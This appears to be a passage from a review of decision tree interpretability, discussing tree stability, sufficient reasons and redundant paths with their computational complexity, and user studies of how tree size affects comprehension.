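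The method was tested on six medical datasets. In one example, on 930 patients with sarcoma, doubling the data and retraining shrank the tree chosen by ordinary cross-validation from depth 4 with five features to depth 2 with two features, a distance of 11.21 percent. The tree chosen for stability kept the same features and only one threshold moved slightly, a distance of 0.18 percent.

Across the six datasets, the researchers report a 38 percent improvement in stability for a 4.6 percent loss in predictive power. These figures compare the most stable of the remaining trees (average AUC 0.763) with the most accurate one (0.80), not with ordinary CART. On three of the six datasets, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC than a cross-validated CART tree, so an analyst who switches from CART may lose no predictive power.

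The top features became more consistent by much less than the 38 percent suggests. The researchers repeated the procedure on ten random divisions of each dataset and counted how many different features ever ranked among the top three. The count was 7.7 for the most accurate trees and 7.3 for the most stable ones, while perfect agreement would have given three. The method looks useful for a hospital that wants its tree to change gradually, but it does little to establish which features matter. Stability alone is also weak evidence of truth, since a procedure that always split on age at 50 would be perfectly stable whatever the data contained.

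### One tree to represent a forest

An artificial representative tree condenses a random forest into one small tree. In *Beyond Point Prediction*, Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) start with every one-split tree they can make from the forest's splits. They measure each one's average distance from the trees in the forest, based on either predictions or the features used, and keep the closest. They then add splits one at a time, as long as each brings the tree closer to the forest. The finished tree makes all the predictions without the forest.

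On 21 benchmark datasets and a health survey, these trees used the same features across training samples much more consistently than ordinary trees did. Ordinary trees predicted slightly better and gave narrower prediction intervals. That may be a good trade for someone who reads the tree to learn about the features. However, the consistent features are just those the forest tends to select, and other trees may predict well without them.

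A single representative tree can also hide a division among the trees. If half the trees in a forest rely on test A and half on test B, a tree close to all of them may represent neither group well. Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, therefore group similar trees and show the rules and features of each group. One representative tree is reasonable if nearly all the trees fall into one group, but if there are two or three large groups, showing a tree from each would be more honest.

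### What to report beside a single tree

An analyst who publishes one tree should explain how they chose it and how many different prediction rules fit about equally well, within a stated margin. If they make claims about features, they should report the lowest and highest reliance on each feature across those rules and name any features that can replace one another. For a decision about one person, the most useful addition is the share of those rules that agree with the tree's prediction.

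For the clinic, a short note would be enough:

> This tree uses only test A and misclassified 20 of 100 patients. Three other rules misclassified 21 or 22. One of them uses only test B, so these data do not show that A matters more than B. The tree and the other three rules all agree on 66 patients and split two to two on the other 34.

A doctor could use this note to order another test for the 34 patients. If listing the good trees is impractical, the analyst can retrain the tree on bootstrap samples and report how often each feature and prediction recurs. Resampling finds only a small part of the Rashomon set, so a good tree that uses other features may exist even when the retrained trees closely agree.

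## Is the path through a tree the shortest reason for its prediction?

A path is always a correct reason for a tree's prediction, but it can contain conditions that the prediction did not need. Suppose a house has smoke detectors in the kitchen, bedroom, hall and cellar, and an alarm sounds if any of them detects smoke. A tree that predicts the alarm might check the rooms in that order and stop at the first one with smoke. If only the cellar has smoke, the path includes the absence of smoke in the other three rooms, even though the smoke in the cellar was enough to set off the alarm. Someone who takes the whole path as the reason might wrongly think that the lack of smoke in the kitchen contributed to the alarm.

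Checking the rooms in a different order doesn't remove the redundant tests. An exact tree has to check all four rooms before it can rule out an alarm. If only the last room it checks has smoke, it predicts "alarm" after four tests, although the last test alone guarantees that prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove this for the rule "yes if any of m features is on", for any m. A path can therefore be m times as long as the shortest reason, even in the smallest possible tree.

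The smoke tree has five leaves, and three of its paths contain unnecessary conditions. If each room has smoke half the time, independently of the others, 7 cases in 16 follow one of these three paths.

A path can include conditions that the prediction doesn't need, because the leaves of a tree cannot overlap. "Smoke in the kitchen" and "smoke in the cellar" are both good reasons when both rooms have smoke, but the tree has to send that case to a single leaf. The path to the cellar leaf therefore has to exclude every case that an earlier leaf covers. Similarly, if a clinic diagnoses anyone with at least five of nine symptoms, a patient's path may contain five yeses and four noes, although the five yeses are enough for the diagnosis.

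### Computing a sufficient reason

A sufficient reason is a set of feature conditions that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and from which none can be dropped. In symbols, a set S of features guarantees the prediction of model f for case v if

f(x) = f(v) for every x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S

and S is a sufficient reason if this fails as soon as any feature is removed from it. For numerical features, Izza and colleagues keep the range given by the path, such as "aged 25 or under", instead of the person's exact age. The reason then holds for everyone in the leaf.

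A simple algorithm computes a sufficient reason from a path by testing the path's conditions one at a time. It drops a condition and follows the tree from the root again, taking every branch that the remaining conditions allow. If any of these branches leads to a leaf with a different prediction, the algorithm restores the condition. Otherwise it leaves the condition out. A single pass is enough, because a condition that was needed is still needed after others are removed. The number of steps is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

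Izza and colleagues apply this to a published optimal sparse tree that predicts whether x has won a game of tic-tac-toe. One of the tree's paths has five tests.

| Condition on the path | Other prediction possible without it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No x in the centre | No | Leave out |
| No x in the top left | No | Leave out |
| x in the bottom right | Yes | Restore |
| No x in the bottom left | No | Leave out |
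| x in the top right | Yes | Restore |

The sufficient reason is "x in the bottom right and x in the top right". In the real game these two corners aren't enough to win, because x also needs the square between them. The reason is sufficient only for the tree's prediction, and this tree is about 83 percent accurate.

The words "whatever the other features are" can also cover combinations that never occur. Suppose "over 30" and "over 50" are separate yes-or-no features, and a path predicts yes for people who are over 30 and over 50. If people who are not over 30 get a no, the method keeps both conditions, because "over 50" alone would not guarantee a yes for an impossible person who is over 50 but not over 30. One of the algorithms that Izza and colleagues describe lets the analyst rule out such impossible cases, which can shorten the reasons.

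Sufficient reasons also help when a value is missing. If the kitchen detector is broken, nobody can follow the smoke tree past its first test, but smoke in the cellar is still enough to determine the prediction. McTavish and colleagues use sufficient reasons to make predictions in cases where a missing value would prevent following the tree's tests in order.

### How common are redundant paths?

Optimal sparse trees are trained to be small, but they have redundant paths too. Izza and colleagues examined four published trees of this kind and found that 55 to 75 percent of the paths in each contained at least one unnecessary feature. These trees have five to nine leaves, so that is three to six paths per tree. The redundant paths covered 37 to 48 percent of the possible inputs.

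The researchers also trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, IAI, which they limited to depth 6, and ITI, which could grow much deeper trees. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in IAI's trees were redundant, and these paths covered 20.1 percent of the possible inputs. In ITI's trees, an average of 46.9 percent were redundant, covering 37.7 percent of the possible inputs. The percentages varied widely from tree to tree, including among IAI's trees.

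| Dataset | Leaves | Redundant paths | Possible inputs on those paths | Average share of features to spare on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| Mushroom | 20 | 80% | 44% | 24% |
| COMPAS | 39 | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Bank | 57 | 5% | 12% | 18% |
| Letter | 64 | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Pendigits | 61 | 0% | 0% | – |

The last two trees are among the largest, but they have almost no redundancy, probably because they have many possible predictions (26 letters and ten digits). A condition is unnecessary only if every leaf that becomes reachable without it gives the same prediction, which is much less likely with 26 possible predictions than with two. The four-leaf bike tree has no redundancy because each leaf predicts a different number of rentals.

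Izza and colleagues report the most extreme results for much larger trees, in some of which the unnecessary features outnumbered the needed ones by more than seven to one. In a thyroid tree of depth 48, one path had a length of 40, while its sufficient reasons used five or six features. Comparing those numbers probably exaggerates the problem, because the thyroid data have only 21 features, so the path must test some of them several times. Merging the repeated tests into ranges would shorten the path considerably. The saving was smaller in a tree for income data, where a path of length 16 had sufficient reasons with eight features.

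### Does this make trees uninterpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not be considered interpretable if "interpretable" means having succinct explanations. They worry, for example, that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that decided a diagnosis.

Izza and colleagues' own results suggest that the problem is moderate in shallow trees. With a depth limit of 6, four-fifths of the possible inputs fell on paths that needed every feature. In the trees that the paper lists, about a quarter of the features on a redundant path were unnecessary on average, or one or two conditions out of five or six. Removing the redundancy is also quick, taking an average of 0.06 seconds for a whole IAI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train it. Izza and colleagues accept this, and argue that the real advantage of trees is that a computer can find rigorous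 explanations for them quickly.

That is a weaker advantage than the one people usually have in mind when they choose a tree. The drawing shows exactly how the tree reached its prediction, but not the shortest reason for it. A person can trace five tests by hand. To discover that three of them were unnecessary, they have to check every leaf with a different prediction. The tic-tac-toe tree has three such leaves. A tree with a hundred leaves may have fifty, and then most people would need software to find the shortest reason and would have to trust its output.

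A shorter reason can also leave out something that matters. In the clinic's tree that splits on blood test B and then on A, B never changes the prediction, so "A is high" is a sufficient reason for predicting illness. But among the patients with a high A, 31 of 33 were ill if B was also high, compared with 9 of 17 if B was low. Dropping B leaves the predicted class the same but hides a fall in the estimated risk from 94 to 53 percent. A doctor who acts on the risk should see the full path. (Whether people understand shorter reasons better is a separate question, which only experiments with people can answer.)

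### One prediction can have many reasons

Dropping conditions from the path finds one sufficient reason, and dropping them in a different order can find another. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tree that identifies Cattleya orchids from four features. For a plant with all four, the path checks that it is fragrant, has one or two leaves, has large flowers and is sympodial (it grows by side shoots). If the method drops "one or two leaves" first, it ends with "fragrant and sympodial". If it drops "fragrant" first, it ends with "one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial". No condition can be removed from either reason, but the second is longer.

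The number of reasons can grow very fast. Suppose that every node of a tree tests a different feature and that, for a particular case, both sides of each split lead to the same prediction until the last split before the leaves. If each side has N sufficient reasons, a reason for the whole tree can fix the feature at the root and use any of the N reasons on the side that the case takes. It can also ignore the root and combine a reason from each side. This gives

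N + N² reasons

The number of reasons grows from 1 at depth 1 to 2 at depth 2, 6 at depth 3, 42 at depth 4 and 1,806 at depth 5. Audemard and colleagues prove that the number can grow exponentially, even if one counts only the smallest reasons.

They also measured this on 90 datasets, using CART without a depth limit, so the trees were large. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of which involved very different pixels. The table gives medians for four other datasets. Each threshold on a numerical feature counts as a separate feature.

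| Dataset | Features in one reason | Features in every reason | Features in at least one reason | Number of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Recidivism | 14 | 6 | 60 | 10,387 |
| Spam | 15 | 9 | 68 | 15,712 |
| Lending | 16 | 8 | 226 | about 459 trillion |

A lender could pick the reason that sounds most acceptable, as it could when choosing among good trees. "You were refused because of X" may be true even though another reason, without X, is equally true. Naming the features that appear in every reason is therefore more informative. Audemard and colleagues can find these features in polynomial time. For the orchid, only "sympodial" is in every reason.

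"What if" explanations are less of a problem because a tree has at most one smallest set of changes for each leaf with a different prediction, so a program can list them all quickly. The orchid would no longer count as a Cattleya if it were not sympodial, if it lost both its fragrance and its low number of leaves, or if it lost both its fragrance and its large flowers. For an applicant who wants to know what to change, such a list is more useful than one of 459 trillion sufficient reasons.

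### Finding the smallest reason in trees and linear models

Reasons differ in length, so one might want the smallest. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that finding the smallest reason is NP-hard for decision trees, as is finding an optimal tree. The path to each leaf with a different prediction conflicts with the case on certain features, and a reason must include at least one of those features for every such leaf. Finding a set of features that does this is easy, but finding the smallest set can require searching a huge number of combinations.

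For linear classifiers with yes-or-no features, the smallest reason is easy to find. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 2, where

score = 4 × (steady job) + 3 × (savings) + 2 × (owns home) − 3 × (missed payment)

An applicant has a job, savings and a home, and has never missed a payment. With no features fixed, the score could be as low as −3. Fixing the job raises this worst case by 4, the savings and the clean payment record by 3 each, and the home by 2. The worst case has to rise by 5 to make the prediction certain, so no single feature is enough, but the job and the savings together are. In general, one fixes the features in order of how much they raise the worst case, largest first, until the prediction is certain. No other set of the same size raises the worst case more, because each feature's contribution is the same whatever the others are.

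Barceló and colleagues compare trees, linear classifiers and neural networks on four questions. In the table, "easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "hard" means that none exists under standard assumptions.

| Question about a prediction | Tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest features one must change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
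| Do these features guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If only these features are known, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

The last row reverses the order of trees and linear classifiers. In the smoke tree, we can add up the leaves to find that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 of the cases with a clear kitchen lead to an alarm. A linear classifier has no leaves to add up, and counting the combinations that reach a given score is a hard problem. This disadvantage is small in practice, because a program can approximate the count quickly, or compute it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers.

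The difficulty of finding the smallest reason for a tree's prediction also matters less in practice than in theory. In 11 of the 12 datasets for which Audemard and colleagues give detailed results, reasons found in a single pass had the same median length as the smallest reasons. When they used a solver to list all the smallest reasons, the median time was over a second on only two of the 90 datasets.

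A reason that is easy to find can still be long. If a linear model takes a majority vote over 21 features, every reason includes at least 11 of them, and the prediction for a person with all 21 has 352,716 reasons of that length. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, and they note that their comparison depends on the questions chosen. The comparison supports the view that trees and linear models are both easier to explain than neural networks, but it doesn't show that either is easier to explain than the other.

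### Reasons that usually hold

Even a reason from which no condition can be removed may be too long for people to use. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) therefore considers reasons that guarantee the prediction in, say, 95 percent of possible cases instead of all of them.

These reasons are much harder to compute, because dropping conditions one at a time no longer works. Suppose a tree predicts no when exactly two of three features are on, and yes otherwise. For a case with all three on, the tree predicts yes, and suppose a reason must keep that prediction in at least 60 percent of the cases that match it, counting all combinations equally. If any one condition is dropped, the prediction stays at yes in only half of the matching cases, so the method restores it and ends up keeping all three. But if all three are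 dropped together, the prediction is yes in five of eight cases, or 62.5 percent, so none of the conditions was needed.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding such a reason is hard even if it doesn't have to be the smallest. The problem becomes easy for some kinds of tree, including monotone ones, in which turning a feature on never changes a yes to a no. Approximation doesn't help in general. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) shows that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish cases where a small set of features almost guarantees the prediction from cases where even a weak guarantee takes nearly all the features.

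These papers also calculate the percentage as if all combinations of the remaining features were equally likely, but some are more common than others among real applicants or patients. A reason that holds in 95 percent of combinations could therefore fail for most of a bank's applicants.

### Making the reasons shorter from the start

An algorithm can build a tree whose paths use few features, instead of shortening the paths afterwards. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, measure a path by the number of different features it tests, so three tests of temperature count as one feature. On 20 datasets, their algorithm was about as accurate as CART and gave much simpler explanations. It also guarantees that the number of features and the depth are both within a factor of the best possible that grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases.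 Cicalese and Laber (2025) repeat this guarantee in a later version. However, a tree built to use few features can still test unnecessary ones. Every exact tree for the smoke alarm has a path with four features, of which three are unnecessary.

*Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) comes closer to solving that problem. Its method trains several small trees and applies them in sequence, stopping at the first positive prediction. One positive prediction settles the answer, so the explanation is only the path through the tree that made it. Explanations for positive predictions were over 40.8 percent shorter than in an ordinary tree. Negative predictions don't get this benefit, because every tree has to agree on them.

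Recent work still treats shortening a path and removing its redundant steps as separate goals. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026), for instance, limits the number of steps a person has to follow but does not guarantee that every step is needed.

McTavish and colleagues remove the redundancy by rewriting the whole tree as a list of rules joined by "or". They collect the paths that lead to yes and simplify them with a standard method from logic, then do the same for the paths that lead to no. Because the rules can overlap, each contains only the necessary conditions. For the smoke alarm, the result is "kitchen or bedroom or hall or cellar", which is far clearer than the tree.

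The shortest list of reasons may omit some. If a tree checks B when A is true and C when A is false, the rules "A and B" and "not A and C" cover every yes prediction. But "B and C" is also a sufficient reason, and someone for whom both are true might find it the most natural one. McTavish and colleagues offer a longer list that includes every sufficient reason, but the orchid and lending examples show that this list can be enormous.

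Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object that the simplification can take exponential time and memory. They show that a program can answer the same questions in polynomial time without rewriting the tree, including why the tree made a particular prediction. On trees chosen to trigger the worst case, their algorithms were orders of magnitude faster. McTavish and colleagues expect the simplification to be quick for trees with few leaves, which are the only ones whose rules a person could read in full. So an analyst can print the rules beside a small tree, but for a large one it makes more sense to compute the reason for a prediction on request.

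## How large can a tree be before people stop understanding it?

There is no single limit, because following one path through a tree is a different task from understanding the whole tree. In a balanced tree of depth 10, a loan applicant could check the ten answers that led to a refusal, but a regulator who wanted to know how the tree treats everyone would have to study all 1,024 leaves. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) therefore uses two measures of complexity. The critical measure for a whole tree is the number of leaves, since each leaf gives one rule, and for a single prediction it is the number of conditions a reader has to check.

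At five seconds per question, following a path of ten questions takes less than a minute, while reading all 1,023 splits of the tree takes almost an hour and a half. Readers are also more likely to make a mistake on a longer path. If a reader gets 3 percent of the questions wrong, the chance of answering every question correctly is 91 percent for a path of three and 74 percent for a path of ten.

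### A survey with trees of up to 11 leaves

The most detailed evidence on size comes from *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), a survey of 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as birds and fish, using features such as feathers and fins. Piltaver and colleagues chose animals so that every respondent would know the subject. The 11 main trees had 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered every question and the other 17 did only the first task. All 69 worked in or studied computing. The experts had doctorates in data mining, and the students had taken at least an introductory course in it.

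| Task | Average time | Correct, all | Correct, experts | Correct, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% | 99% | about 97% |
| Say which features would have to change to give another class | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% | about 96% | about 96% |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that do not fly | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

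Students could follow a path nearly as well as experts, but they were much worse at finding something new in a tree, which requires scanning and comparing many leaves. Piltaver and colleagues point out that surveys of students alone could therefore give biased results. The difference also matters for anyone who hopes to learn from a tree, because a person who classifies cases without mistakes may still miss an interesting pattern in it.

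To find out what makes a question hard, Piltaver and colleagues changed one property of the tree or question at a time. The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer the question mattered most. In the classification task, they made 18 comparisons in which this depth rose by one step while the number of leaves and the number of branches per split stayed the same. Respondents took significantly longer to answer in 13 of the comparisons and rated the question significantly harder in 16. Accuracy did not change, probably because the task was so easy that the few errors were careless. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, and only on nontrivial questions. If a case reaches its leaf after two questions, the reader can ignore the rest of the tree, however large it is.

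When respondents rated whole trees, the number of leaves mattered most. Its correlation with the average rating of difficulty was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the number of nodes and 0.57 for depth. In a direct comparison, over 90 percent found a tree with four leaves easier than one with ten. Depth made almost no difference when the number of leaves stayed the same. Respondents compared two trees with nine leaves, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4, on a scale from −3 to 3, and the average was 0.15. (Both trees had splits with three branches, which is how nine leaves fit into a depth of 2.)

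The 0.97 correlation is between the number of leaves and the average ratings of 11 trees about one subject. Individual respondents usually differed from the average by up to one point on a five-point scale, so the number of leaves predicts one person's rating less well. Counting leaves also ignores which paths people use most. Piltaver and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that adds up the branches a reader faces on the way to each leaf and gives more weight to leaves with more cases. For a tree with two branches at every split, this is twice the average number of questions per case. The measure's correlation with the ratings was 0.94, about as high as for the number of leaves.

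How a tree was drawn mattered about as much as its size. On the same scale, respondents preferred a diagram to an indented text version of the same tree by 2.31, the four-leaf tree to the ten-leaf tree by 1.92, and meaningful feature names to meaningless ones by 1.54. The figure for the diagram may be too high, because respondents were used to that style from the rest of the survey.

Checking a statement containing "not" slowed people down more than added depth or leaves did, and it led to more errors. Paths with many unnecessary "no" conditions, like those in the smoke alarm tree, may therefore be harder to read than other paths of the same length, though the survey tested negation only in its questions.

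Piltaver and colleagues warn that their results hold for trees of modest complexity and urge caution in applying them to large ones. On average, respondents did not rate even the hardest tree as "difficult to comprehend". The survey is therefore good evidence that trees get harder to understand as they grow from 3 to 11 leaves, but it doesn't show at what size people stop understanding them.

### Can people work out a model's output by hand?

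Piltaver and colleagues studied people who had some training, and used a familiar subject. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online for *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* and gave them artificial data with two to five features, named only by letters. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For each model, they worked out the yes-or-no prediction for one input, then answered a "what if" question about a slightly different input. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

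| Model | Original input correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Trees did best on both questions, and the networks' score of 54 percent was not significantly better than guessing. Guessing alone gives 50 percent, so the gaps are larger than they look. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, then for the original input, 54 percent knew it with the tree, 27 percent with the logistic regression and 20 percent with the network.

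People also took noticeably longer with networks than with the other models, sometimes more than 30 minutes. They answered the "what if" questions much faster than the original ones for all three models. Slack and colleagues conclude that people were reasoning about the change rather than repeating the whole calculation.

The comparison is a little unfair to logistic regression. Participants saw the tree as a diagram, but for the regression they had to fill in a worksheet. They multiplied each feature by its weight, added the results, and converted the total to a probability with a formula that most people would need a calculator for. That last step was unnecessary for making the prediction, because the probability is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero. Slack and colleagues also suspect that some participants did not understand the regression and network tasks. A worksheet that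 stopped at the total might have narrowed the gap, though people would still have had to multiply decimals.

To compare models of different kinds, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to make a prediction. At each split of a tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and compares the value with the threshold. Their two examples, with 17 operations for a path of five splits and 32 for a path of ten, fit the formula

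operations = 3 × splits on the path + 2

The number of operations therefore depends on the path a case takes, not on the number of leaves. Across the experiment, people took longer as the number of operations rose. Accuracy clearly fell for trees but showed no clear trend for regressions and networks, perhaps because their operation counts varied less.

Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. By the formula, a path in a tree would need about 33 splits to reach 100 operations, but this would be a poor limit for trees. The only models of that size in the experiment were neural networks, which require people to multiply decimals, and that is much harder than checking whether one number is below another, as a tree requires. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the number of operations or the type of model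 caused the difficulty.

The 77 percent for trees in Slack and colleagues' study is far below the 97.6 percent for classifying animals. Its participants had less training, unfamiliar features and trees with no limit on depth, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. But a bank should not assume that its applicants will read a credit tree as accurately as computer scientists read a tree about animals.

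### Trees compared with weights, tables and text

More recently, *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested whether people could still use a tree they could no longer see. In the study, 340 people predicted a neural network's answers about wines or mushrooms. One group learned from a tree, another from the weights of a linear model, and a third from both. The trees and linear models imitated the network and agreed with it on 90 percent of the cases shown, so someone who followed them perfectly would have scored 90 percent. People could see the explanation on some trials and had to rely on memory on others.

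| Data | Tree visible | Tree from memory | Weights visible | Weights from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% | no significant change |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% | no significant difference from memory | 72.3% |

The tree worked better than weights for mushrooms as long as people could see it, and weights worked better than the tree for wine when people worked from memory. Rawshan and colleagues think this is partly because the mushroom features had more nonlinear effects. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree.

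Trees are hard to remember because they have many parts. To use a full tree of depth 3 from memory, a person must recall seven features, seven thresholds and eight predictions, all in the right order. A linear model with six features has six weights and a constant. In a preliminary study with 24 students, Rawshan and colleagues found that some remembered only whether each feature raised or lowered the linear model's prediction, not the exact weights. Students who tried to recall a tree sometimes forgot which feature came next or used the threshold from a different split. A doctor who applies a tree from memory may therefore need a much smaller one than a doctor who can look at it.

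Rawshan and colleagues also compared trees of depth 2 with trees of depth 3 and found no significant difference. Some groups may have had only about 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the extra level. The researchers had also excluded 300 people, nearly half of those who tried, for failing questions about how to read the explanations. The results therefore describe only people who had already shown that they could read a small tree.

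In a second task, people had to change one feature so that the network's prediction would switch. For wine, they succeeded 26.8 percent of the time with the tree and 43.6 percent with the weights, and for mushrooms there was no significant difference. A change that crosses a threshold in the tree need not change the prediction of the network it imitates, so the wine result does not necessarily contradict the idea that trees are good at "what if" explanations. Slack and colleagues' 77 percent is a better guide to "what if" questions about a tree that makes the predictions itself.

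Beginners may also find a tree's rules easier to read in a table than in a diagram. Huysmans and colleagues compared trees, rules and decision tables in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). In their tables, exactly one entry applies to each case. Business students new to all three formats classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favoured the tables. However, a table with one entry for each leaf would become just as unmanageable as the tree when there are hundreds of leaves.

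How well people understand a tree also depends on their experience with computing. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people tried to predict what a computer-controlled agent would do. On average, those who saw a tree scored significantly higher than those who read a text description, but people with little background in computing scored higher with the text.

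Even a very small tree can put some people off. *EUCA* (2021) showed non-experts a tree with two features and two levels. Some called it logical, but one said it looked like a computer program, and another thought it would be hard to explain to their family. One participant wanted to start with the small tree and click on a branch to see more detail, and another wanted the tree to mark their own position. Both suggestions would let a person find one path in a large tree without reading the rest of it.

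### Easy to read, but understood?

Ratings and correct answers can overstate how well people understand a model. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people to judge statements about explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree. Some statements followed from the explanation, and others went beyond what it could support. For example, a "what if" explanation lists features that would change the prediction, but it doesn't show how important those features are to the model in general.

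People understood charts of feature importance and pictures of the model's regions best, but they also drew the most unfounded conclusions from them. The model's structure (for a tree, its splits and leaves) was harder to understand but less misleading. People who drew unfounded conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits. Readers may therefore rate a small tree highly without knowing what it leaves out.

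People also sometimes reject a tree because it is too small. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) calls the evidence on size "limited and conflicting" and gives two examples. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a tree's rules because they were too short. In a survey of 100 students, which covered several programs for learning trees and rules, larger models did not reduce understanding and may have improved it by showing more steps.

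These findings are compatible with Piltaver and colleagues' results if people were judging different things. Doctors can understand a rule with two conditions and still not believe it, because in their experience a diagnosis depends on more than two symptoms. A tree that has to convince an expert may therefore need to be larger than one that a beginner has to apply.

Some kinds of complexity also slow readers down more than others. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports six experiments with sets of rules about two topics, one of them recipes. Introducing new concepts that readers had to look up or work out slowed them down in both topics. Adding more lines slowed them significantly only for recipes, and repeating the same features had no significant effect in either. According to Slack and colleagues, the experiments had 900 participants, and complexity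 had no clear effect on accuracy. It isn't settled whether these results apply to trees. If they do, a path that tests temperature three times may be easier to read than one that tests three different features. That would support the measure used by Souza and colleagues, which counts the different features on a path.

### Where does interpretability end?

Lipton argues that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has nine weights and four constants, so a person could write the whole model on a small card. A balanced tree of depth 10 has 1,023 thresholds and 1,024 predictions. Lipton is clearly right if transparency means being able to inspect every part of the model.

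For a single case, though, the tree requires only ten comparisons, while the network requires nine multiplications, several additions and a rule for each hidden unit. People can also see all 13 numbers without understanding what they do together. Slack and colleagues' participants had the full calculation for a small network in front of them and still did no better than chance when one input changed. The experiment can't show how large a tree must be before people do equally badly, because it didn't test trees with as many operations as the largest networks.

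*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) makes a related objection to trees that approximate a simple relationship badly. If the boundary between two classes is the line y = x, a tree breaks it into many small steps, and the paper argues that a person learns no more from the resulting rules than from the weights of a neural network. This is an exaggeration, since a person could still use the tree to check any one prediction. But the objection is right about the model as a whole, because someone could read every rule correctly and never notice that the class depends only on whether y is greater than x.

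Cynthia Rudin defends small trees rather than trees in general. She thinks people should design models they can read from the start instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards. Babbar, Rudin and colleagues treat having few leaves as the main thing that makes a tree interpretable. A reader can then examine the model's whole reasoning and criticise its flaws. The group cites the animal survey and a 2018 study in which Zhou and colleagues asked people to rate trees. Both found that fewer leaves were better.

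More surprisingly, Zhou and colleagues found that among trees with the same number of leaves, people rated deep ones as more interpretable than shallow ones, possibly because a deep tree with few leaves is close to a chain, which a person can read like a list. A chain with eight leaves has depth 7, while a balanced tree with eight leaves has depth 3. But if half the remaining cases leave the chain at each split, the average case needs only about two questions, compared with three in the balanced tree. Piltaver and colleagues found no preference for depth, but they compared only one pair of trees.

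In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) asks the narrower question of how well a person can grasp the function that a trained model computes. Räz argues that people grasp trees and linear models in different ways. In a linear model, a feature has the same effect everywhere, so someone who learns how the model responds at one point knows how it responds at every other. In a tree, the prediction in one region reveals nothing about the others, so a reader has to first learn how the tree divides the inputs and then learn the value in each region.

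This may explain why ratings of whole trees are so closely related to the number of leaves, since every new leaf is another separate fact. Räz also concludes from this that trees are interpretable only when they are small. A tree with no size limit can match any finite dataset exactly, however complicated the pattern, and nobody can grasp an arbitrarily complicated pattern. Linear models with many features are similarly hard to grasp. A tree or linear model that uses only a few features can still be easy to grasp, even if the dataset has hundreds.

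Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree, so he doesn't have to say how many leaves are too many. That seems right, because nothing in the experiments suggests a sudden change at a particular size. But it doesn't help an analyst choose between a tree with 12 leaves and a linear model with 12 weights. Räz discusses a similar problem in multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that builds a model from lines that bend at breakpoints and from products of those lines. When MARS simplifies a model, it applies one penalty for extra terms and another for extra breakpoints. Räz notes that no theory determines how large one penalty should be relative to the other, so analysts make a practical choice. There is also no theory for weighing leaves against weights, and only tests with readers could give that choice a better basis.

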